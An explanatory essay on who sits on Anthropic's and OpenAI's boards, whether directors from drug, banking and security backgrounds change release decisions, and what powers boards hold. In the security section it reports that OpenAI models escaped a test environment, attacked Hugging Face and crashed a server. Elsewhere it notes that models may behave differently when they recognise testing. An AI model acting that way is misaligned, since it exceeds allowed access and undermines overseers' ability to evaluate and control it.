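# Outside directors from regulated industries on AI company boards, and whether they change safety decisions

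## Boards of AI developers and the people on them

Since 2024, some of the companies that build the most capable AI models have appointed people from medicine, banking, public health and national security to their boards of directors, which are legally responsible for overseeing the companies. The board of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, includes the chief executive of the bank BNY, a former head of the US National Security Agency, and a physician who once led drug development at the biotechnology company Genentech. People disagree about whether such directors change what an AI developer does about safety. This matters most when a company decides whether to release a new model, delay it, restrict who may use it, or withhold it.

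### What a board does

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both incorporated in Delaware, where the law places a corporation's management under the direction of its board. In practice, directors leave nearly everything to the executives, but they appoint the chief executive, set that person's pay and can dismiss them. They also approve the budget, large acquisitions, new share issues and any sale of the company. Product launches usually don't need the board's approval, though a board can require it.

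A board can have legal powers that are very hard to use. OpenAI's directors used the strongest of these on 17 November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors pressed for a reversal, and Altman returned four days later.

Boards do much of their detailed work in committees of a few directors each. Nearly every large company has one for its accounts and one for executives' pay, and US rules require large banks to have one for risk. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which helps oversee the safety and security of its models. OpenAI's counterpart is the Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to halt a release.

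Directors do all this part-time. The full board of a large American company typically meets fewer than ten times a year, and many directors, including the current chief executives of Novartis and BNY, have demanding jobs elsewhere. Between meetings they depend on papers that the company's managers write, so despite their considerable authority, they have little information that management has not chosen to give them.

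An outside director is a board member who is not an employee or manager of the company. An independent director must also have no ties to the company that the applicable rules treat as compromising, a narrower test than the everyday meaning of "independent". The test used by Nasdaq, the exchange where Anthropic applied to list its shares, mainly covers employment, family and money. A director fails if the company employed them in the past three years. A director who is an executive of a customer or supplier fails if, in any of the past three years, payments between the two firms exceeded 5 per cent of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. An AI developer with revenue of $40 billion could therefore receive up to $2 billion a year from a bank and still count the bank's chief executive as independent, provided its board found no other relationship likely to interfere with that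 person's judgement.

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, lists three things its directors must balance: shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

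Under Delaware law, directors satisfy this balancing duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and do not make a decision that no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so other people whom a model might harm cannot. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Directors of a public benefit corporation can hold back a profitable model without breaching their duty to shareholders, and in most circumstances they could release the same model without breaching their duty to anyone else. The discretion this gives a small number of people is a large part of why others argue about who sits on these boards.

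### Anthropic's directors and trustees

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) matches each seat to the people who fill it, based on the certificate of incorporation as it stood before the company's stock market listing. Holders of common shares had elected the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors holding preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital (Palazzolo, *Anthropic*, organisation chart). Since the listing in November 2026, the co-founders together have had just over half the votes for those three seats.

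| Director | Background | Joined | Elected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive | 2021 | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | Co-founder, president and chair of the board | 2021 | Common shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Venture investor at Spark Capital | 2023 | Preferred shareholders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder and long-time chief executive of Netflix | May 2025 | Trust |
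| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper; former White House deputy chief of staff | February 2026 | Trust (by inference) |
| Vas Narasimhan | Physician; chief executive of Novartis; appears to sit on the safety and risk committee | April 2026 | Trust |
| Vacant on 7 October 2026 | Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, held the seat until May 2026 | | Trust |

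Liddell's entry needs the qualification because Anthropic (2026) did not say who chose him when it announced his appointment. Because the other three seats were already filled, loops inferred that the trust had chosen him.

When Narasimhan joined in April, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board. Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned the following month, and loops presumes the reason was a conflict of interest. That left three directors from the trust and three from shareholders. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive could break a tie, so in practice the trust's majority lasted a few weeks. The trust could restore it at any time by naming another director, but it had not done so by 7 October, and it is uncertain whether it did so before the listing. In its S-1, Anthropic describes the trust's directors as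 a majority of the board's "authorized" members, which remains true when a seat is empty.

The trust that controls Anthropic's board is meant to have five members, and by late October 2026 it had four. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board* (Kahn, 2026) lists them.

| Trustee | Background | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works to widen access to medicines in poorer countries | 2023 |
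| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; earlier posts at the National Security Council and the State Department | June 2025 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist; chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 2006 to 2014 | July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist; former dean of science; member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence | October 2026 |
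| Vacant in October 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, held the place from January to August 2026 | |

Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to Anthropic's announcement of Fontaine's appointment. Trustees hold no shares and do not answer to management, but some have had other ties to the company. Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Stubbs had advised Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on AI and, in that post, helped its staff and students get access to Claude and other models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

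Stubbs's connection is weak, probably weaker than that of a chief executive whose firm buys an AI company's products. Cuéllar's move raises a more general problem. If trustees can later take executive jobs at the company, those who want one have a reason to stay on good terms with the people who would hire them. A rule against holding shares does not remove that incentive, though there is no sign that Cuéllar acted on it.

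### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI has two boards with nearly the same members. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Stokel-Walker puts the Foundation's stake at 26 per cent, but the Foundation controls the company through a separate right to appoint and remove all its directors. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board but also oversees safety across the company.

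*OpenAI再纳两名金融老将，IPO棋局渐明* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, listed ten OpenAI directors in July 2026, after two banking executives joined the board. Nine of the names are reliable. The tenth is Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, and the list omits Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor who joined the board in January 2025. Friar may have replaced Ogunlesi, but a mistake seems more likely, because the eight directors of late 2025, including Ogunlesi, and the two newcomers also make ten. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September.

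OpenAI last announced the safety committee's full membership in September 2024, when the committee became an independent body. The members were Zico Kolter (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. The final column below uses that list and adds Christiano, who was appointed later.

| Director | Background | Joined | Board | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair of both boards) | Former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce | November 2023 | Both | Not in 2024 |
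| Sam Altman | Co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI | Returned March 2024 | Both | Not in 2024 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora | 2018 | Both | Member in 2024 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Oncologist; former head of product development at Genentech; former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 | Both | Not in 2024 |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer; former general counsel of Sony | March 2024 | Both | Member in 2024 |
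| Paul Nakasone | Retired general; former head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command | June 2024 | Both | Member in 2024 |
| Zico Kolter | Professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | August 2024 | Foundation only | Chair |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi (or Sarah Friar) | Infrastructure investor (or OpenAI's finance chief) | January 2025 (Ogunlesi) | Probably both | Uncertain |
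| Robin Vince | Chairman and chief executive of BNY | July 2026 | Both | Uncertain |
| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank | July 2026 | Both | Uncertain |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center; adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | September 2026 | Foundation; non-voting observer at the company | Member |

Christiano has now served in the governance of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust and left for the government in 2024. Because his government post conflicts with his role at OpenAI, he will take no part in the government's work on matters concerning OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations, the OpenAI Foundation disclosed. The government therefore loses some of his expertise in the subject for which OpenAI recruited him.

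Announcements of appointments are weak evidence of why a company chose a director, because a company praises everyone it appoints. The two banking appointments look at least partly like preparation for selling shares. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interprets them that way, and OpenAI was considering a listing as soon as 2027. Anthropic said it wanted Narasimhan for his record of bringing medicines through regulation and for a shared belief in what AI could do for health care. His regulatory record is directly relevant to how a company decides that a product is safe enough, but the shared belief would be just as good a reason to appoint a director who wanted the products out sooner.

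### Three kinds of background

The people in the tables have at least three kinds of experience, which differ in the decisions they have had to make. Discussions of these appointments often group together everyone from a serious-sounding institution.

Narasimhan, Vince and Vélez run regulated firms and have spent years subject to a public authority's decisions. A drug regulator judges each new medicine on trial evidence before anyone may sell it. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic, so he has repeatedly had to decide whether evidence was good enough to submit to a regulator who could reject it. Bank supervisors are more concerned with the whole firm, including its capital and controls, and do not normally license individual products. Vince, who now works at BNY, was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs (康, 2026, *OpenAI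 董事會迎金融界雙雄 強化 AI 應用與治理*). At an investment bank, that job includes telling profitable colleagues to take less risk.

Narasimhan previously chaired the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the drug industry's lobbying group, and remains on its board. Because he runs a regulated firm, he knows the approval process as an applicant with a financial stake in the outcome.

Bernanke and Nakasone both ran public bodies, but of different kinds. Bernanke has experience as a regulator, because the Federal Reserve supervises banks and can order them to stop a practice. Nakasone's agencies gathered intelligence and defended or attacked computer networks. That work is clearly relevant to the theft of models and their use in hacking, but it did not involve licensing products. Fontaine has held government posts but has not headed an agency. Christiano's work at the Center for AI Standards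 and Innovation was the closest to the subject, since he helped evaluate frontier models there, but the centre has no general power to approve or forbid a release.

Shah and Desmond-Hellmann come from public health. Organisations like theirs decide where to spend money and which treatments to spread, and they judge the results across whole populations, including people who are never their customers. Corporate boards rarely think this way. However, working in public health is not the same as having faced a regulator, and Shah's work at the Clinton Health Access Initiative does not make him experienced in drug approval.

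Some directors have experience in more than one of these fields. Desmond-Hellmann led product development at Genentech before she ran the Gates Foundation, so she has worked in both the drug industry and public health. Narasimhan also worked on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis programmes early in his career. Liddell has worked in the White House and as finance chief of General Motors. US safety regulators can force General Motors to recall cars, although a finance chief is not closely involved in the engineering.

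Regulated-industry experience is fairly rare on these boards, if it means senior work in a field where a public authority must approve products or can stop operations. Of the six Anthropic directors in the table, Narasimhan clearly has it and Liddell arguably does. Of the eleven at OpenAI, the clear cases are Vince, Vélez and Desmond-Hellmann. Several other well-known directors, including Nakasone, are on the boards for a different kind of expertise.

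The two developers also seem to have placed their drug-industry directors differently. Narasimhan appears to sit on Anthropic's safety and risk committee. Desmond-Hellmann was already on OpenAI's board when the company named the four members of its Safety and Security Committee in September 2024, but she was not one of them. OpenAI may have added her since, but its known choices lean towards technical and security expertise. They include a machine learning professor, who chairs the committee, a former intelligence chief and now an alignment researcher. If she is still not on it, the committee with the most direct authority over whether a model is safe enough to release lacks the OpenAI director with the most experience of making that kind of decision about drugs.

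### Google DeepMind, Meta AI and xAI

Three other large developers are overseen by the boards of parent companies with many other businesses. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Meta AI to Meta, and xAI to the rocket company SpaceX. Their directors have to divide a handful of meetings a year between AI models and search advertising, social networks or satellites. Some directors have relevant backgrounds. Alphabet's board in 2025 included Robin Washington, a former finance chief of the drug company Gilead Sciences, and Roger Ferguson, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve. Meta's included Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and Robert Kimmitt, a former deputy Treasury secretary. SpaceX is itself a regulated firm, since it needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration to launch rockets. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, has long sat on its board, but as an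 executive she is not an outside director.

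## The case for directors from regulated industries

Drug companies and aircraft makers have spent decades deciding whether products that could do serious harm are safe enough to sell, while AI developers have been doing so for only a few years. People who favour directors from such industries argue that someone who has made that decision many times, under a regulator that could refuse approval, ought to notice when an AI developer is making it badly.

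When Narasimhan joined Anthropic's board in April 2026, the people involved gave slightly different versions of this argument. Daniela Amodei said in Anthropic's announcement that the company thought every day about "getting powerful new technology to people safely and at scale", and that Narasimhan had been doing exactly that for years. Shah, who chairs the trust that chose him, spoke instead of a career spent "stewarding breakthrough science responsibly", and of the trust's job of finding directors who balance stockholders' interests against the mission. An executive who was only good at getting products approved and sold would fit Amodei's description but not Shah's, which implies a willingness to sometimes hold a product back. That willingness is what would change a release decision. It isn't clear from Narasimhan's own statement which version he had in mind. He said that technology could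 transform medicine "when deployed responsibly" and that Anthropic was setting the standard for developing AI.

This does not seem to be a general appointment policy. Two months earlier, Anthropic had published Amodei's praise for Liddell's record of helping organisations get things right "when the stakes are highest", which would suit almost any senior executive. According to Anthropic, Shah's reasons for making Cuéllar a trustee were mostly geopolitical. The S-1's list of the expertise that Anthropic expects of its trustees covers AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but not medicine or product regulation. Business Today's *Why Vas Narasimhan’s entry to Anthropic’s board matters ahead of IPO* (2026) connected his appointment to another motive, the credibility that a company needs before it sells shares.

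OpenAI made a narrower case for Nakasone in June 2024, citing his knowledge of cybersecurity. His first task was to join the Safety and Security Committee. Expertise in cybersecurity is easier to assess than good stewardship.

### A public disagreement

Narasimhan has since publicly contradicted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei told investors before the listing that AI could cure cancer within a decade. Narasimhan rejected such forecasts in remarks the Financial Times published on 23 November, four days after the shares began trading. He thought it would take ten years just to cut drug development by four years, according to 自由時報's *AI十年內治癒癌症太樂觀！諾華執行長：新藥研發有望從12年縮短至8年* (2026).

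赵 (2026), in *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观*, gives Narasimhan's reasons at more length. He estimates that scientists understand about 5 per cent of what happens in the human body, so nobody can predict a drug's effects well enough to skip testing it on animals and then on people. If researchers could convince regulators that their predictions were reliable, regulators might relax the trials. He hopes that within ten years average development time will fall from 12 years to 8 and the success rate of drugs entering human trials will rise from 8 per cent to 12 per cent.

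He was talking about drugs, but the reasoning also applies to AI models, since their developers can't yet reliably predict a model's behaviour by examining its insides. A director who thinks that biology and clinical trials set the pace of new cures will probably also give less weight to the common argument that every month's delay in releasing a model postpones them. Still, someone who runs a drug company can fairly easily contradict a chief executive about medicine. Asking the same chief executive to hold back a model that competitors are about to match would be much harder, and the interview is weak evidence that Narasimhan would do it.

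### How a medicine gets from trial to patients

The case depends on the procedures that people in the drug industry are used to. In the United States, a company that wants to try a new drug on people first sends its laboratory and animal results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency has 30 days to object, and it can halt the trial at any later point. An ethics committee must also approve the trial and can withdraw its approval.

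Phase 1 usually tests the drug in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a dose they can tolerate. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in perhaps a few hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands more. Before phase 3 starts, the company writes down its primary endpoint, the single result that decides whether the trial succeeds, such as the number of heart attacks within three years. It also fixes how many patients it will enrol and how it will analyse the data. Otherwise it could choose whichever measure made the drug look best after seeing the results.

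In most large phase 3 trials, the patients, their doctors and the company's managers do not know who is receiving the new drug. An independent data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians, does know, and it reviews the results for each treatment group while the trial is running. If patients on the drug are dying faster, the committee recommends stopping the trial. The company formally makes the decision, but if it carried on, it would have to explain itself to the regulator, the ethics committees and eventually the courts.

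After a successful trial, the company applies for approval. FDA reviewers analyse the patient data themselves rather than relying only on the company's summary. A standard review takes about a year, and approval covers a particular use. Herceptin, a breast cancer drug that Desmond-Hellmann worked on at Genentech, won approval in 1998 only for patients whose tumours made too much of the protein HER2. People from this industry are therefore used to releasing a product for some uses and not others.

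Once a drug is on sale, its manufacturer must report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days of learning of them. The agency can demand new warnings or further studies, or withdraw approval. In the European Union, each manufacturer must also have a "qualified person", a named individual with prescribed training who certifies that every batch meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. Authorities can suspend a qualified person who neglects the job. Managers can pressure that person but can't sign the certificate themselves.

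### Torcetrapib

In 2006 Pfizer's most important experimental drug was torcetrapib, a pill that raised "good" cholesterol. The company hoped it would replace Lipitor, then the best-selling medicine in the world, whose patents were close to expiring. Its main phase 3 trial enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. All of them took the active ingredient in Lipitor, and half also took torcetrapib. The drug did very well on the measures that had made it look promising, raising good cholesterol by about 72 per cent and lowering bad cholesterol by about 25 per cent.

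On Thursday 30 November 2006, Pfizer's executives told investors that they planned to apply for approval of torcetrapib the following year. On Saturday 2 December, they learned that the trial's monitoring committee had found 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 among the others. Pfizer stopped the trial that day and abandoned the drug.

The difference was small for any one patient. Each group had about 7,530 people, and 1.09 per cent of those on torcetrapib had died, against 0.68 per cent of the others, or one extra death for roughly every 240 people treated. No doctor could have noticed this from their own patients. If the drug had made no difference, the 133 deaths should have split about evenly, with a standard deviation of just under 6 in each group's count. The torcetrapib group's 82 deaths were 2.7 standard deviations above an even split. Chance alone would produce a gap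 at least this large, in either direction, about 7 times in 1,000, which was below the committee's preset limit of 10 in 1,000. The final count, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2007, was 93 deaths in the torcetrapib group against 59 in the other.

Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the drug. On the Monday after the announcement, its shares fell about 11 per cent, cutting roughly $21 billion from its market value.

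Supporters of directors from the drug industry can draw two lessons from this. First, a product can improve on every measure its makers are watching and still kill people, which is useful to remember when a developer presents a new model's test scores. Second, the deaths were first seen and counted by people other than the executives who had just promoted the drug to investors, and by the time those executives learned the number, there was very little left to dispute.

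Narasimhan's company faced a similar decision four months after he joined Anthropic's board. On 24 August 2026, Novartis halted trials of an experimental cell therapy after learning that three patients had died from complications of a severe immune reaction, according to The Jakarta Post's *Novartis pauses trials of experimental cell therapy after three deaths* (2026). Twin Cities News Talk's *Autoimmune Drug Trials Halted Following Patient Deaths* (2026) reported that eight trials were suspended. Halting trials after patient deaths is normal in the drug industry, and regulators would probably have forced Novartis to stop if it had not done so itself. Neither case shows how a drug executive behaves when nobody else can stop the product.

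### How far the comparison with AI holds

Most steps in the approval of a medicine have a rough counterpart in the release of an AI model.

| Step for a medicine | Who can stop it | Nearest step for an AI model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with criteria fixed in advance | Company, ethics committee, regulator | Tests against the danger thresholds in the developer's safety framework | The developer sets the thresholds and can change them |
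| Data monitoring committee | Company, on the committee's advice | Review by an internal safety group or a board committee | The developer's staff usually run the tests and see the results first |
| Approval for a particular use | Regulator | Decision by executives, sometimes with a board committee's review | Usually no outside authority has to agree |
| Certification of each batch | Named qualified person | Internal approval of each new version | The law gives no named person the sole right to sign |
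| Monitoring after sale | Company, regulator | Monitoring for misuse and faults | The developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, but not one that users have downloaded |

The comparison with drug trials is weakest on the endpoint, the outcome being measured. Everyone agreed on what counted as a death in the torcetrapib trial. AI developers are most afraid of events that have never happened, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon that kills thousands of people. They have to test for possible precursors, for example whether the model can answer questions that defeat most biologists. Experts disagree about how much a given score matters. Unlike a patient's liver in a drug trial, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

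A developer that sets limits in advance can still reach one before deciding what should follow. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is safe to release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring as a public benefit corporation, pointed out that the framework set no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the highest level. OpenAI had promised to add them before any model reached that level. It then rated its Astra model "critical" for hacking without having updated the framework, although it had announced in August that it would do so and slow its training in the meantime. This is like choosing a drug trial's stopping rule after patients have started dying. A director from the drug industry would very likely have asked for the missing safeguards much earlier.

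Regulators' limited authority over AI is another problem. American law does not require a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. The EU can restrict a model on its market but does not license it beforehand. Drug executives are cautious partly because they know the FDA will reanalyse their data, and it is uncertain how much of that caution would remain without such a check.

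AI models also change faster than drugs. An average drug takes 12 years to develop and then stays chemically the same, while an AI developer may change its models every month. New tools can also make an existing model more dangerous without any retraining. Medical device regulators have begun to deal with a similar problem. The FDA lets makers of devices that contain AI submit a plan for future changes, and updates that stay within the approved plan don't need fresh approval. Europe's batch certification may suit AI developers even better, because it separates a long review of the product from a quick check of each new version.

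A director could ask for much of this without waiting for a law. The board could insist that outsiders see dangerous test results at the same time as executives, or that one named person sign off on each release and be free to refuse. It is harder to know whether directors with the right background make such requests, and whether it helps when they do. Researchers have looked for an effect of expert directors in hospitals, medical device companies and banks. Shareholders of the drug company Clovis Oncology alleged that its expert board had ignored clear signs of misreported trial results.

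### Security and public health

Experience in security or public health is probably better preparation for emergencies than experience in drug development, which is slow and orderly by comparison. Firefighting agencies in California developed the incident command system in the 1970s, after struggling to work together during a terrible fire season. Under this system, one person is in charge of the response, everyone knows who it is, and that person can act before the facts are complete. Military cyber units have a similarly clear chain of command.

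In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that the test did not have to stop. The models crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. A person with clear authority to stop the test on suspicion, and some practice in doing so, might well have ended it in June. But Nakasone had joined OpenAI's safety committee two years earlier. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs, so we can't tell from this episode whether his experience was useless or never reached the people who needed it.

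Public health officials often have to act on thin evidence, and they see the harm that acting too soon can do. In July 1999 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending RotaShield, a new vaccine against rotavirus, after 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Later estimates put the risk at about one case in 10,000 vaccinated infants. Stopping was easy to defend in the United States, where children rarely died of rotavirus. But the virus was killing more than 400,000 young children a year, nearly all in poorer countries, where the vaccine might have prevented far more deaths than it caused. The next rotavirus vaccine did not reach the American market until 2006.

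Shah's organisation works on access to medicines in these countries. Someone with that background may be better than a drug executive at asking who bears the risk of a release and who loses from a delay, since these are often different groups of people. Such a person would not always favour caution, because public health would sometimes be a reason to release a model sooner.

### Time

Critics of these appointments say serving chief executives are too busy. Narasimhan runs one of the world's largest drug companies and, according to Anthropic's announcement, also sits on the boards of the University of Chicago, Harvard Medical School and the drug industry's lobbying group. In surveys, directors of American listed companies report spending roughly 250 hours a year on each board. If a director spent a quarter of that time on safety and the developer released one significant model a month, the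 director would have about five hours for each model. The published safety report on one model can run to 200 pages.

One reply is that serving executives have current knowledge, and that retired people such as Nakasone and Desmond-Hellmann can put in the hours serving executives lack. A better reply is that members of drug trials' data monitoring committees are also part-time, and many of these committees meet only a few times a year. They can manage because a statistician independent of the company's trial team prepares the figures for them, and they know in advance which results would justify stopping the trial.

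OpenAI's safety committee may lack this kind of help. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired several people to help give away its money. If it had none, replacing a busy director with a less busy one would solve only part of the problem, since either would rely on papers prepared by management.

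### Directors whose companies are customers

A more serious criticism is that some of these directors run companies that buy from the developer they oversee. Vince's BNY and Vélez's Nubank are significant enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website. Not For Private Gain says these relationships may create conflicts of interest. A customer may want new models early and cheaply, and may also want to stay on good terms with a supplier its business has come to depend on.

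The conflict does not always favour a faster release. Bank supervisors hold a bank responsible for the software it uses, so the head of a bank has good reason to dislike a model that leaks data or invents figures. But a customer's interest in safety covers only harm to the customer. A model that works perfectly for BNY could still help someone else attack a hospital's computers.

Defenders of the OpenAI appointments can point to the terms on which the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure. Directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security, so Vince and Vélez may not consider what their own companies would gain. But it would be very hard to prove that a director had broken this rule. The agreements also require a majority of independent directors, but they let the board judge whether an outside relationship compromises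 a director's independence. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to say which directors it counted as independent and by what standard.

Narasimhan's position is more complicated, and it is unclear whether Novartis is an Anthropic customer. US rules require an S-1 to describe transactions above $120,000 in which a director has a material interest, but an ordinary software contract with a director's employer might not count. BioSpace's *Novartis CEO joins Anthropic board, embedding AI in the heart of biopharma* names Novartis's competitors Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and AbbVie as Anthropic partners, so Narasimhan could see commercial information about them. Fierce Pharma's *Novartis CEO Vas Narasimhan joins Anthropic’s board* notes that Novartis also has a research partnership with Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. This gives Narasimhan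 business ties to one of Anthropic's main rivals.

Since Narasimhan joined, Anthropic has moved closer to his own business. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) disclosed that the company had started its own search for drugs, including treatments for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. 赵 adds that it has been buying small biotechnology companies and building laboratories. Novartis agreed in October 2025 to pay about $12 billion for Avidity Biosciences, which was developing drugs for several muscular dystrophies. The two programmes may not overlap, but Anthropic's board could easily end up discussing a project that competes with one of Narasimhan's.

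Drug research also gives him a stake in what the models can do. A drug company gains from AI that is very good at biology, but the same ability makes a model more useful to someone trying to create a dangerous virus. The board would need his expertise to judge a proposal to restrict a model's answers about biology, and the restriction could hurt his company.

Directors normally handle a conflict of interest by recusing themselves. Recusal works well enough for a contract between Anthropic and Novartis, or a decision to buy a biotechnology company, but badly for the release of a general-purpose model, which affects nearly every customer at once. A director who stepped aside whenever their own company stood to gain or lose would miss many of the decisions where their experience would be useful.

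## The case that a board's powers matter more than its members' backgrounds

Anthropic and OpenAI both leave ordinary release decisions to their executives, so some critics think a board's powers matter more than its members' backgrounds. On this view, directors who object to a safety decision can change it only if they have the authority to block it, hear about it early enough, have staff to check what managers tell them, and are protected from removal for objecting.

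Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a chief executive who has promised customers a new model and reserved the computers to run it. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief sees that a delay would reduce the quarter's revenue. Everyone supported responsible AI when it was a mission statement, but "now someone has to sign off on a missed revenue target". Sharma, who works on international AI standards, asks who can insist on the delay and whether that decision would stand if the chief executive objected.

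He thinks boards should settle this before any dispute starts. They should write down who can pause a release, on what evidence, and who can override the pause, so that a chief executive can't "proceed first and explain later". Before approving a launch, they should ask the finance chief what a 90-day delay would cost. They should also decide in advance what happens to managers who bypass the rules.

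Anthropic could probably afford to delay a new model by 90 days. It had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and its existing models would keep earning money during the delay. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, which makes sense only if revenue keeps growing fast, so it might not be able to afford repeated delays.

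Legal authority can also be insufficient when directors have no protection. OpenAI's directors had a clear right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but most of those who used it soon lost their seats.

In 2023, people were still discussing whether AI developers should have board risk committees. That year, Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society about 50 proposed safety practices, including a permanent board committee to oversee risk management. On average, the experts agreed with all 50, so the survey can't show how much they expected a committee to achieve. Fan and Nguyen, in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, later discussed making a safety committee compulsory for AI start-ups. Anthropic and OpenAI now both have one, and the debate has shifted to what these committees can do.

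### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It centres on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Staff experts assess the risks and write a draft, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. Both the draft and their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans for developing or releasing models can go ahead.

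After the two have approved the report, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust promptly receive it, along with the internal criticism. The criticism is useful because managers often show directors a finished case without the arguments against it. Even so, Narasimhan would be applying his experience of trial evidence to a decision others had already made.

The board and the trust must both approve the report themselves only when a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is an argument that a model adds relatively little danger because other developers' models pose risks anyway. For example, if three competitors already sold models that could help someone make a nerve agent, Anthropic might argue that a fourth would change little. In its earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever competitors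 did. It dropped that promise in a February 2026 rewrite, and the board and the trust must now approve the kind of decision that the promise had largely ruled out.

The policy's wording leaves a lot of room for judgement. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis of the rewritten policy, describes the approvals as applying to any decision based partly on marginal risk. The policy itself sets a higher threshold, which is that marginal risk must play a "major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. If those include deciding what counts as "major", then one of the two people whose decision the directors would review also decides whether they review it.

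Another gap is that Risk Reports do not accompany each new model. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis. The policy does not specify whether the board and the trust ever have to approve these analyses.

According to Sharma's account of the S-1, the board's safety and risk committee helps oversee model safety and security. That description includes no power to block a release, and the Responsible Scaling Policy does not mention the committee. The full board could delegate such a power to the committee or order the executives to hold back any model. But apart from the rule on marginal risk, the policy does not require managers to get the directors' agreement first. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think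 he had seen "any explicit mandate" for deferring to the board on such questions.

Directors have more say over the policy than over the decisions made under it. The board must approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the trust. It also gets quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

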